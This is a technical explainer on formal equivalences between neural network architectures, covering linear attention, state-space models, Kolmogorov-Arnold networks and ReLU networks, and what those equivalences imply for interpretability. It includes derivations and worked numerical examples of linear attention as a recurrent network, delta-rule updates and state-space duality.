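# Formal equivalences between neural network architectures and what they imply for interpretability

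## What it means for two architectures to be equivalent

A neural network's architecture specifies which numbers the network multiplies and adds, and in what order. It is fixed before training gives those numbers their values. Most large language models are transformers, whose attention layers mix information between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words). Alternatives include state-space models, which go through a text from left to right and keep a running summary of it, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single number. Since 2020, researchers have proved that some versions of these designs are exact rewritings of one another, even though they look quite different on paper.

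The proofs matter to interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs, because researchers there often treat readability as a property of the architecture. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as more interpretable than ordinary feedforward networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits the transformer's modular, additive structure with making it unusually easy to decompose. If an exact procedure converts one architecture into another, it is unclear whether either can be more interpretable than the other.

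In *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) give a mechanical recipe for translating an ordinary network into a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. They suggest that users train an ordinary network and then translate it to get a more interpretable one. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the translation adds no information about what the network learned. Either the ordinary network was already just as interpretable and the new form only makes that easier to see, or the translated network lacks whatever made people call its architecture interpretable. Deciding between the two requires knowing what "equivalent" means, and the literature uses the word for at least four different claims.

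### The architectures

Attention layers and state-space models are both sequence layers: they take a list of vectors, one per token, and return a list of the same length. In softmax attention, the standard transformer operation, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values so far, and the weights grow exponentially with the match between query and key:

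$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})}$$

Here $D$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The restriction to $j\le i$, called the causal mask, prevents a next-token predictor from using later tokens.

The cost of this operation grows with the square of the text's length, because every token meets every earlier one. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, proposed linear attention to bring the cost down. It has the same shape, with a plain inner product in place of the exponential:

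$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)}$$

The function $\phi$ transforms each query and key separately. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a $\phi$ that keeps all scores positive. Other authors leave out the denominator, and some leave out $\phi$ as well.

A state-space model (SSM) never compares tokens in pairs. It keeps a state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers, updates it linearly at each step and reads the output from it. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the layer for a single input channel as

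$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t$$

Everything the layer retains about the past has to fit into those $N$ numbers. In older models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every step. In Mamba, the best-known family, they depend on the input, so the layer can take in one token and ignore the next.

The other two architectures are feedforward: a vector goes in, a vector comes out, and there is no sequence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates learned matrices $W$ with a fixed nonlinearity $\sigma$ that acts on each coordinate separately. Without the constant terms it reads

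$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{L-1}\,\sigma\big(W_{L-2}\cdots\sigma(W_0x)\big)$$

With $\sigma(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$ this is a ReLU network. Transformers contain MLPs too, one after each attention layer in the standard design.

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) the nonlinearity sits on the connections. Each connection from node $i$ to node $j$ carries a learned function of one variable, the edge function $\phi_{l,j,i}$ (no relation to the $\phi$ of linear attention), and each node only adds up what arrives:

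$$x_{l+1,j}=\sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

Liu and colleagues build the edge functions from splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces on a grid. With $G$ grid intervals per curve, a KAN has roughly $G$ times as many parameters as an MLP of the same depth and width. They argue that a KAN can usually be much narrower than an MLP, which reduces the number of parameters it needs.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded domain can be built from finitely many sums and continuous one-variable functions. Two layers of edge functions with $2n+1$ nodes between them are enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is readable, even though each one-variable function can be plotted, because those functions can be rough and even fractal, as Liu and colleagues point out. An exact representation can therefore be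 unreadable even in a format that looks transparent, and this caution applies to every conversion between architectures.

### What interpretability researchers look for

The basic unit is the feature, which Barez and colleagues define as a geometric structure in a network's internal vectors whose activation predicts that a concept is present and causally affects what the network does with that concept. In the simplest case, the structure is a direction, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers once hoped to find one feature per neuron.

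Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for this in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated it in very small networks. They trained a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the model kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon, with some interference between them. They call storing more features than there are dimensions "superposition". It is still a hypothesis that superposition also explains the muddled neurons of large language models.

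The usual tool for getting features back out is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites an internal vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$, mostly zeros, and then reconstructs $h$ from it. Training minimizes

$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $D$ is the linear decoder, whose columns are the candidate feature directions, and the second term pushes most of $z$ to zero. A good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks. As Barez and colleagues warn, an SAE can reproduce the vector by a different algorithm from the one the model uses.

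Features describe single vectors. To explain a behavior, researchers look for a circuit, which is the part of the network's computational graph that accounts for the behavior. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. A well-known example in transformers is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) together let the model learn a pattern from its prompt. The standard test for a circuit is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its value from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the output changes.

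Sequence models also have token-to-token influence, which is how much an earlier token contributes to the output at a later one. Softmax attention computes a table of weights that seems to measure this influence directly and is easy to plot, although researchers have long disagreed about how much such a table explains. An SSM in its usual form computes no such table. Barez and colleagues' list of open problems in the field includes how SSMs store information in their states and how to trace a cause through a long chain of state updates.

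Each of these objects belongs to a particular way of doing the computation. A circuit is part of a graph, and if someone rewrites the network with different nodes, the old circuit has no automatic counterpart in the new graph. One working definition of a feature also depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues lean toward calling a feature any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and it is not obvious what should replace the neuron in the state of an SSM.

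Even a single network does not come with one correct interpretation. Barez and colleagues describe work on small networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory. A second team called that explanation incomplete and offered one based on cosets, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a framework to cover them. If careful researchers can disagree this much about one fixed set of weights, a disagreement about which of two architectures is easier to interpret may well be about the descriptions rather than the architectures.

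### Four claims under one name

Some equivalence results show how to convert a single trained model, weight by weight, into a model of another architecture that gives the same output for every input. This is called input-output equivalence, and it does not constrain what happens between input and output. For example, to convert a ReLU network into a KAN, Schoots and colleagues replace the multiplication of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ by a weight $w$ with the edge function $\phi(s)=w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$. Past the first layer, every edge function in the KAN is therefore a multiple of ReLU, up to an additive constant. Plotting these functions shows the original weight matrix in another form, which does not seem to make the network much easier to interpret.

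Other results compare whole classes of models: every function that a network of one kind can compute, a network of another kind can compute as well, at some cost in size. Schoots and colleagues prove for KANs with piecewise linear edge functions that

$$\mathrm{KAN}(L,n,k)\subseteq\mathrm{ReLU}\big(L+1,\;n^2(k+1)\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the width and $k+1$ the largest number of straight segments in an edge function. A two-layer KAN of width 5 whose edge functions have four segments thus becomes a three-layer ReLU network of width at most 100. The 25 curves between two layers of the KAN have turned into 100 neurons, with most of the possible connections between them equal to zero. No function has been lost, but a person who wants to understand the network now has a different set of objects to look at, and more of them. A class result is also no forecast of training.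 The larger class contains the function, and gradient descent in that class may still settle on another one.

Approximation to any accuracy is a much weaker claim than exact reproduction. The architecture in *P1-KAN* (2024) can satisfy either claim, depending on whether its breakpoints adapt. Its edge functions are piecewise linear, so an edge function needs a breakpoint at zero to copy a ReLU exactly. If the breakpoints can adapt, the network can place one there and reproduce an ordinary ReLU network exactly. If they stay on a fixed grid, zero is generally not a grid point, and the network can only approximate the ReLU, with an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. *P1-KAN* proves density in that case, meaning that for any continuous function on the unit cube and any error bound, some network of this type stays within that bound everywhere on the cube.

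A result like this sets no limit on the size of the network and doesn't relate the internals of one model to those of another. It holds for both MLPs and SSMs, so it cannot distinguish between these architectures. Some approximation theorems do give a rate. For a function with a sufficiently smooth KAN representation, Liu and colleagues bound the error with cubic splines by a constant times $G^{-4}$, where $G$ is the number of grid intervals, so doubling $G$ divides the bound by 16. Even then, the theorem covers only the accuracy of the output and leaves out the model's internals, which are what interpretability is concerned with.

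Paper titles can obscure the difference between exact and approximate equivalence. "Transformers are RNNs" (recurrent neural networks) and "Transformers are SSMs" establish exact equivalences for relatives of the standard transformer, not for the standard transformer itself. Converting softmax attention exactly into linear attention would require $\phi$ to produce vectors of infinite length, which Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible. Dao and Gu note that their results cover only certain kinds of attention and that their title is a homage to the earlier one.

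The remaining claim is the narrowest, and the most useful to an interpretability researcher because it reaches inside the models. Two models can differ by a fixed change of basis: one invertible linear map, the same for all inputs and all time steps, turns the internal vectors of one into those of the other. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), which introduced the S4 model, contains the basic lemma for SSMs. For any invertible matrix $V$, the models

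$$(A,B,C)\quad\text{and}\quad(V^{-1}AV,\;V^{-1}B,\;CV)$$

compute the same outputs, and their states satisfy $x=V\tilde{x}$ throughout. (In this notation $x$ is the state and $C$ a row vector.) If the state is a single number and $V=2$, then $A$ stays as it is, $B$ halves, $C$ doubles, and the output does not change. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses the control theorists' term for such pairs, "algebraically equivalent", and applies it also to models whose matrices vary over time.

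Much of what a researcher has found still holds after a fixed change of basis. If a direction $w$ in the first state tracks a concept, then $V^\top w$ tracks it equally well in the second, since $w^\top x=(V^\top w)^\top\tilde{x}$. But the roles of individual coordinates may change, and a concept represented by one coordinate in the first state may be spread over all of them in the second.

Models that are equivalent algebraically may not be equivalent when computed with finite precision. The purpose of the lemma for S4 was to choose $V$ so that $A$ becomes diagonal and the layer runs fast. But for the transition matrix S4 builds on, the required $V$ has entries that grow exponentially with the size of the state, so a computer with finite precision cannot use it.

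### Privileged bases

Whether a layer's individual coordinates are worth studying depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. They use the word "neuron" only for an axis of this kind.

A ReLU layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the function it computes depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU maps $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The rotated layer therefore computes a different function. The maps that can be applied before a layer and undone after it without changing its function make up the layer's symmetry group, which differs between architectures.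 The nodes of a KAN also have a privileged basis by this definition, because each edge function takes exactly one coordinate as input.

The standard contrast is the residual stream of a transformer, the vector that runs through the whole network and to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. Apart from normalization, the other components read from it and write to it only through learned matrices, so one can multiply everything that goes into the stream by an invertible matrix $M$, multiply every matrix that reads from it by $M^{-1}$, and get a model that behaves identically although all of its coordinates have changed. A change of weights that preserves the input-output map is called a function-preserving reparameterization. Because this one works for every invertible $M$, nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 17 of the residual stream a better direction to inspect than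 any other. The same is true of the state of an SSM with an unrestricted transition matrix, where the $V$ of the S4 lemma plays the role of $M$.

Elhage and colleagues warn that although a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes, they often don't. A layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so each feature can't have its own axis. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons came to respond to unrelated concepts even though there were enough neurons for every feature. It makes sense to ask whether a neuron means something only when the basis is privileged, and even then the neuron may not mean anything.

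The definition can also mislead in the other direction. In trained transformers, the coordinates of the residual stream are special, although the argument from $M$ implies that they should not be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust the weights in training. If they are right, a theorem about architectures alone could not establish how a network's features are oriented relative to those coordinates, because the orientation also depends on how the network was trained.

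Proofs can establish which functions two architectures share and how their internal vectors correspond. Controlled experiments, which vary one ingredient of training at a time, can show what makes features align with coordinates. Analyses of trained models in rewritten form test whether a tool made for one architecture detects real structure in another. Comparisons of separately trained models are closest to the choice a developer faces, but they are the hardest to interpret because two such models rarely differ only in architecture.

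## Proof that linear attention is a recurrent network

The proof is short because it only regroups a sum. In linear attention, the current token's query is a plain factor in each term of the weighted sum, so it factors out. The remaining sum is a running total over the earlier tokens. The layer is a recurrent network because it updates this total at each token and computes its output from it.

### The derivation

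Softmax attention and linear attention are both cases of a general formula, in which a function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how well a query matches a key:

$$y_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)}$$

In softmax attention, $\mathrm{sim}$ is an exponential, which the layer has to evaluate afresh for each pair of query and key, so it has to keep all the earlier keys. Katharopoulos and colleagues replace it with $\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a query or key into a list of $C$ numbers. Written as a row vector, the numerator is then

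$$\sum_{j\le t}\big(\phi(q_t)^\top\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j^\top=\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top$$

Every term on the left is a number times a row vector. Matrix multiplication is associative, so one can multiply $\phi(k_j)$ by $v_j^\top$ first, and $\phi(q_t)$, which is the same in every term, moves outside the sum. The same step works in the denominator. The two sums that remain do not involve the query:

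$$S_t=\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top,\qquad z_t=\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)$$

Here $S_t$ is a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each entry of a value vector, and $z_t$ is a vector, the running normalizer. Each new token adds one term to both, starting from zero:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^\top,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad y_t=\frac{S_t^\top\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top\phi(q_t)}$$

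These equations define a recurrent network whose state is the pair $(S_t,z_t)$. They hold for every input of any length. A transformer built from such layers is therefore a stack of recurrent networks, where each attention head has its own state.

The attention and recurrent forms of a linear attention layer use the same learned matrices for queries, keys and values, and differ only in the order of the arithmetic. Translating a ReLU network into a KAN, by contrast, produces a new set of parameters. Training code commonly uses both forms at once. It cuts the text into chunks, computes token-to-token scores inside each chunk, and passes a state from one chunk to the next. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain this method in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a review of this family of layers.

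The proof needs a $\phi$ of finite length, which rules out the exponential score but allows others, such as the squared inner product $(q^\top k)^2$. This score is the inner product of two lists, one containing all $D^2$ pairwise products of the coordinates of $q$ and the other containing those of $k$, so attention with this score is exactly a recurrent network with a larger state. According to Katharopoulos and colleagues, this saves computation only for texts longer than about $D^2$ tokens. In their experiments they used $\phi(x)=\mathrm{elu}(x)+1$, which equals $x+1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. It leaves the length of the vector unchanged, and unlike ReLU it has a nonzero gradient for negative inputs.

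### Three tokens, computed both ways

A small example shows what each form makes visible. It uses two-dimensional keys and single-number values, with no feature map or normalizer, so the state is a list of two numbers. The query at the last token is $(1,2)$.

| Token | Key | Value | Score with the query | Contribution to the output | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) |
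| 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 | (2, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | (3, 4) |

In attention form, the output is the sum of the contributions, $2+6+3=11$. In recurrent form, the layer adds key times value to the state at each step, ending at $(3,4)$, and then takes the dot product with the query, which gives $1\cdot3+2\cdot4=11$. The attention form splits the 11 into three parts, one for each token, while the recurrent form splits it into 3 and 8, one for each coordinate of the state.

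### Two histories with one state

Now take a text of only two tokens, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values 3 and 4. The state is again $(3,4)$, so the query $(1,2)$ again returns 11, and every other query also returns the same answer after both texts. If the same tokens then follow both texts, the two states stay equal, so the layer cannot produce different outputs for them.

The running normalizer does not help in general, although it would separate these two texts, since it is $(2,2)$ after the first and $(1,1)$ after the second. If we keep the three original keys and change the values from 2, 3, 1 to 3, 4, 0, the state is still $(3,4)$, the normalizer is still $(2,2)$, and the scores are still 1, 2 and 3. But the contributions change from 2, 6 and 3 to 3, 8 and 0. The third key is the sum of the first two, so raising the first two values by any amount and lowering the third by the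 same amount leaves the state unchanged. Some combination of the keys cancels in this way whenever a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions, which is normal for a layer meant for long texts.

The attention form shows how much token 3 contributed to the output, but the state and the query alone are consistent with any value for that contribution. *V-CoLA* (2026), a paper on compressing image tokens, accordingly calls retrieval from such a state implicit.

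To get the table of contributions, a researcher has to record the key and value of every token, which is the growing store that the recurrent form was meant to avoid. In a laboratory this is usually possible by running the text again, but a method that works only on the state, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on states, does not have these records. It may find what the layer has stored, but the algebra does not guarantee that it can find which token put it there. Replacing the whole state in a patching experiment replaces the contributions of all earlier tokens at once. To remove only token $j$ from the layer's memory, one needs its recorded key and value in order to subtract $\phi(k_j)v_j^\top$ from $S_t$ and $\phi(k_j)$ from $z_t$.

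The attention form is informative only if its keys and values are the ones that actually produced the state. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, prove that applying a matrix built as a sum of key-value products to a query gives the same result as unnormalized attention over those pairs. They apply this to ordinary trained weights: the output of a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals the output of its initial weights plus attention over every input it received in training, with the error signals as values. They call this form "potentially more interpretable" because its attention weights indicate which training examples a test input activates. They also note that a matrix can be written as attention in more than one way. For instance, the state $(3,4)$ equals a single pair with key $(3,4)$ and value 1. With the query $(1,2)$, that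 pair has a score of 11 and gives the correct output, 11, although no token in either text had that key.

### Fast weight programmers

The result is older than linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that it reproduces a design that Schmidhuber published in 1991. In a fast weight programmer, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights reads the input and, at every step, changes the weights of a second, "fast" network by adding the product of two vectors to them:

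$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad y_t=W_t q_t$$

This is linear attention without the feature map and normalizer, and $W_t$ is the transpose of $S_t$. The match is exact if we remove the nonlinearity that the 1991 design allowed on the updated matrix and add a learned projection for the query, which the design lacked. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra further back, through a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues to 1964 work on the perceptron by Aizerman and colleagues.

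In the older description, the state $W_t$ is the weight matrix of a small linear network that maps keys to values, and the layer updates this network as it processes the text. A researcher may therefore learn more by studying what the matrix does to a given query than by looking at its entries one at a time.

An attention layer without the softmax can store every key and value it has processed, but it could compute the same outputs from a matrix of fixed size. Irie and Gershman conclude that the larger memory of a standard transformer is useful only because the softmax can select one item out of many.

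### How much a state can hold

If all keys have length 1, reading the state with the key of token $i$ gives

$$S_t^\top k_i=v_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(k_j^\top k_i)\,v_j$$

The first term is the stored value. The rest is interference from every other token whose key overlaps with $k_i$. In the three-token example, reading with the first key $(1,0)$ gives 3 instead of 2, because the third key overlaps with it. The interference is zero for every choice of values only if the keys are orthogonal, and a $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d$ orthogonal keys.

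Schlag and colleagues tested this limit by training layers with 64-dimensional keys to read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one of the keys. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When feature maps expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began at roughly that many pairs. Softmax attention did best, though it was hard to train to full convergence with more than 500 keys.

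The limit of $d$ pairs applies to exact retrieval, but a language model often only has to rank the right token first. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) analyses this weaker requirement for the best possible matrix, which need not be a plain sum of products. The limit then grows nearly as fast as $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix, but a number of pairs proportional to $d^2$ is still too many. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) argues that the overlaps between keys also matter, so two sets of keys with the same nominal dimension can need very different amounts of memory.

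Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured capacity by training small models on a similar recall task. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a state with $S$ entries supported about $S/32$ correct recalls, so 1,024 entries held about 32 pairs. At a fixed state size, increasing the number of trained parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew. They then trained a single layer with the same state size as a layer in their language models, which have about 340 million parameters. With plain linear attention, this layer recalled 3,018 of 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens.

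In the argument from two histories, the values can be any real numbers. If each value must instead represent a token from a known list, most of the alternative histories are ruled out, and a trained network can often recover which value went with which key, even though the algebra alone does not determine the pairing. But the state is a sum, so it does not depend on the order in which the pairs arrived unless the keys or values carry information about position.

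Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four linear-attention variants with softmax attention on tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text. The linear models' prediction loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) higher on these tokens, while the difference on all other tokens was at most 0.04 nats. Such repetitions make up only 1.7 percent of the text, which may be too few to teach the skill. Without changing the architecture or state size, they repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context. This closed the long-distance gap to a normally trained softmax model but made general language modeling slightly worse. Poor recall in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that its state is full.

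### Overwriting instead of adding

The additive rule never removes anything. If a text first binds a key to one value and later to another, the state holds the sum of both. Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first reads the value that the state currently returns for the new key, $\bar v_t=S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, and then writes only the difference:

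$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t-\bar v_t)^\top$$

The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$ from the current input. With a key of length 1 and $\beta_t=1$, the new value replaces the old one completely.

Suppose the values 3 and 4 are stored under the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the state is $(3,4)$. A new token has the key $(0,1)$ and the value 10. Addition gives $(3,14)$, but the second value should be 10. The delta rule with $\beta=1$ gives $(3,10)$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ it gives $(3,7)$, halfway between the old value and the new. At about the same time, Peng and colleagues proposed another rule, which shrinks the entire state before each write. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, their rule gives $(1.5,7)$, so it also halves the unrelated first value.

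The delta rule preserves earlier associations only if their keys are orthogonal to the new one. In the three-token example, the state after two tokens is $(2,3)$, and reading it with the third key $(1,1)$ gives 5 instead of the correct value, 1. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the inverse of this key's squared length, the delta rule corrects the reading by subtracting 2 from both coordinates, which leaves $(0,1)$. But the first key now returns 0 instead of 2, and the second returns 1 instead of 3. The order of the tokens now matters too. If the third token had come first and the other two had followed with $\beta=1$, the final state would have been $(2,3)$.

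An attention form exists for this rule too, and it raises a new question about what to plot. The training formulas in *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) show how it works. For a text processed in one piece from an empty state, with keys and values as the rows of $K$ and $V$, the layer applies ordinary unnormalized attention to corrected values $U$:

$$U=TV,\qquad T=\Big(I+\mathrm{tril}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\beta)KK^\top,-1\big)\Big)^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(\beta)$$

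The operation $\mathrm{tril}(\cdot,-1)$ keeps only the entries below the diagonal, which are the overlaps of each key with earlier keys. In the example, with strengths 1, 1 and $\tfrac12$, the values 2, 3, 1 become the corrected values 2, 3, −2. The query $(1,2)$ still has scores 1, 2 and 3, and the output is $2+6-6=2$. Multiplying the scores by $T$ gives weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the original values, and the output is again $-1+1.5+1.5=2$. Both sets of weights are exact, but the first token's weight is 1 on the corrected values and −0.5 on the original values, because the third corrected value subtracts part of the first value. A researcher who reports "the attention weights" of such a layer has to say which values they apply to.

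The new rule clearly improved language modeling. Schlag and colleagues trained small, 40-million-parameter models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity (lower is better). The additive rule reached 38.3, the delta rule 35.5 and softmax attention 34.1. In a larger configuration, they carried the state across the whole text without resetting it. The additive model then failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4.

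### The current family of update rules

Since 2021, researchers have proposed many variants. Irie and Gershman bring them together as choices of a single formula, the state update. With the feature map left out, some of the best known are:

| Layer | Update of the state | What it does to old content |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | keeps everything |
| RetNet | $\lambda S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | shrinks it by a constant factor |
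| Mamba-2 | $\lambda_t S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | shrinks it by a factor that depends on the input |
| Gated linear attention | $\mathrm{diag}(a_t)S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$ | shrinks each row by its own factor |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$ | corrects what the new key returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\lambda_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t(v_t-\lambda_tS_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$ | shrinks, then corrects |

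Each rule is also one step of gradient descent on a loss for the current key and value. For the delta rule, the loss is $\tfrac12\|v_t-S^\top k_t\|^2$, the squared error of the fast network when it predicts the current value from the current key. For the additive rule, the loss is $-v_t^\top S^\top k_t$, which has no minimum, so repeating the same pair makes the stored value grow without bound. The shrinking factors correspond to a penalty on large weights.

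Newer layers refine these update rules. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, separates the strength of erasing from the strength of writing. But no rule of this kind enlarges the state. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) makes this point about both forgetting and the delta rule, and proposes a three-dimensional state instead. In the recall test with 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet returned 3,442, which is more than the 3,018 returned by plain addition but of the same order.

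Current layers also differ from the 2020 design in ways that affect how to interpret them. Most have dropped the running normalizer. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, which scales queries and keys to length 1 and normalizes the output instead. Its scores can therefore be negative and do not sum to one. The layer also runs a short convolution over neighboring positions before it forms keys and values. The key at position $j$ therefore mixes token $j$ with the tokens just before it, so a weight on position $j$ partly reflects those earlier tokens.

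The new rules also change what a layer can compute. Irie and Gershman report that layers that only shrink the state cannot decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, while DeltaNet can if $\beta_t$ may go up to 2. Every rule in the table is still linear in the previous state, so unrolling it over time always gives a matrix of token-to-token weights. If the layer shrinks its state by a single factor per step, this matrix is the ordinary query-key scores multiplied by a mask of accumulated decay.

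## Proof that some state-space models are masked attention, and where it stops

State-space models also have a matrix of token-to-token weights, and the size of the state limits its rank. Dao and Gu proved that a state-space model is a form of masked attention if it shrinks its whole state by a single factor at each step, and they built Mamba-2 on this result. The proof does not extend to softmax attention, and it covers only the core of a working Mamba layer.

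### From the recurrence to one matrix

If the state starts at zero, substituting the SSM update $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$ into itself gives, after three tokens,

$$h_3=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3$$

Each input enters the state through its own $B$ and then passes through every later transition. The output $y_t=C_t^\top h_t$ is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}M_{ts}\,x_s,\qquad M_{ts}=C_t^\top A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s$$

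For a text of $T$ tokens, these weights form a lower-triangular $T\times T$ matrix $M$, and the layer computes $y=Mx$.

This matrix cannot be arbitrary, because whatever the first $m$ tokens contribute to later outputs has to pass through the state $h_m$. Take the block of $M$ with rows $t\ge m$ and columns $s\le m$. Each of its entries splits at position $m$:

$$M_{ts}=\big(C_t^\top A_t\cdots A_{m+1}\big)\big(A_m\cdots A_{s+1}B_s\big)$$

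The left factor is a row of $N$ numbers that depends only on $t$, and the right factor is a column of $N$ numbers that depends only on $s$. The block is therefore a matrix with $N$ columns times a matrix with $N$ rows, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $N$. A lower-triangular matrix is $N$-semiseparable if every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. About $NT$ numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, whereas an unrestricted lower triangle has about $T^2/2$ entries.

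Conversely, every $N$-semiseparable matrix is the matrix of some SSM with $N$ numbers in its state. Specialists in structured matrices knew this in other terms, and *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves it by constructing the SSM. An SSM with a state of size $N$ can therefore produce exactly those tables of token-to-token weights that meet the rank condition. If another kind of layer produces a table with a block of rank greater than $N$, no SSM of that size can match it.

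### One shared decay gives masked attention

Suppose now that $A_t=a_tI$, so the layer multiplies all coordinates of the state by the same number at each step. These numbers can move to the front of the product:

$$M_{ts}=(a_ta_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\;C_t^\top B_s$$

The second factor is an inner product between a vector from position $t$ and a vector from position $s$, just like a score in linear attention. Let $L$ be the matrix of accumulated decays, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, and let $\circ$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. Then

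$$y=(L\circ CB^\top)\,x$$

This is structured state-space duality. $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. If every $a_t$ is 1, $L$ is the ordinary causal mask, and the layer is linear attention without a feature map or normalizer.

The three tokens from the linear attention example show the effect of the decay. The keys are again $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the values are 2, 3 and 1, and the last query is $(1,2)$. The layer now halves its state at steps 2 and 3 before it writes the new token.

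| Token | Score | Accumulated decay | Value | Contribution | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | (1.5, 2.5) |

In attention form, the output is $0.25\cdot2+0.5\cdot6+3=6.5$. In recurrent form, applying the query to the final state gives $1\cdot1.5+2\cdot2.5=6.5$. Without decay, both forms gave 11.

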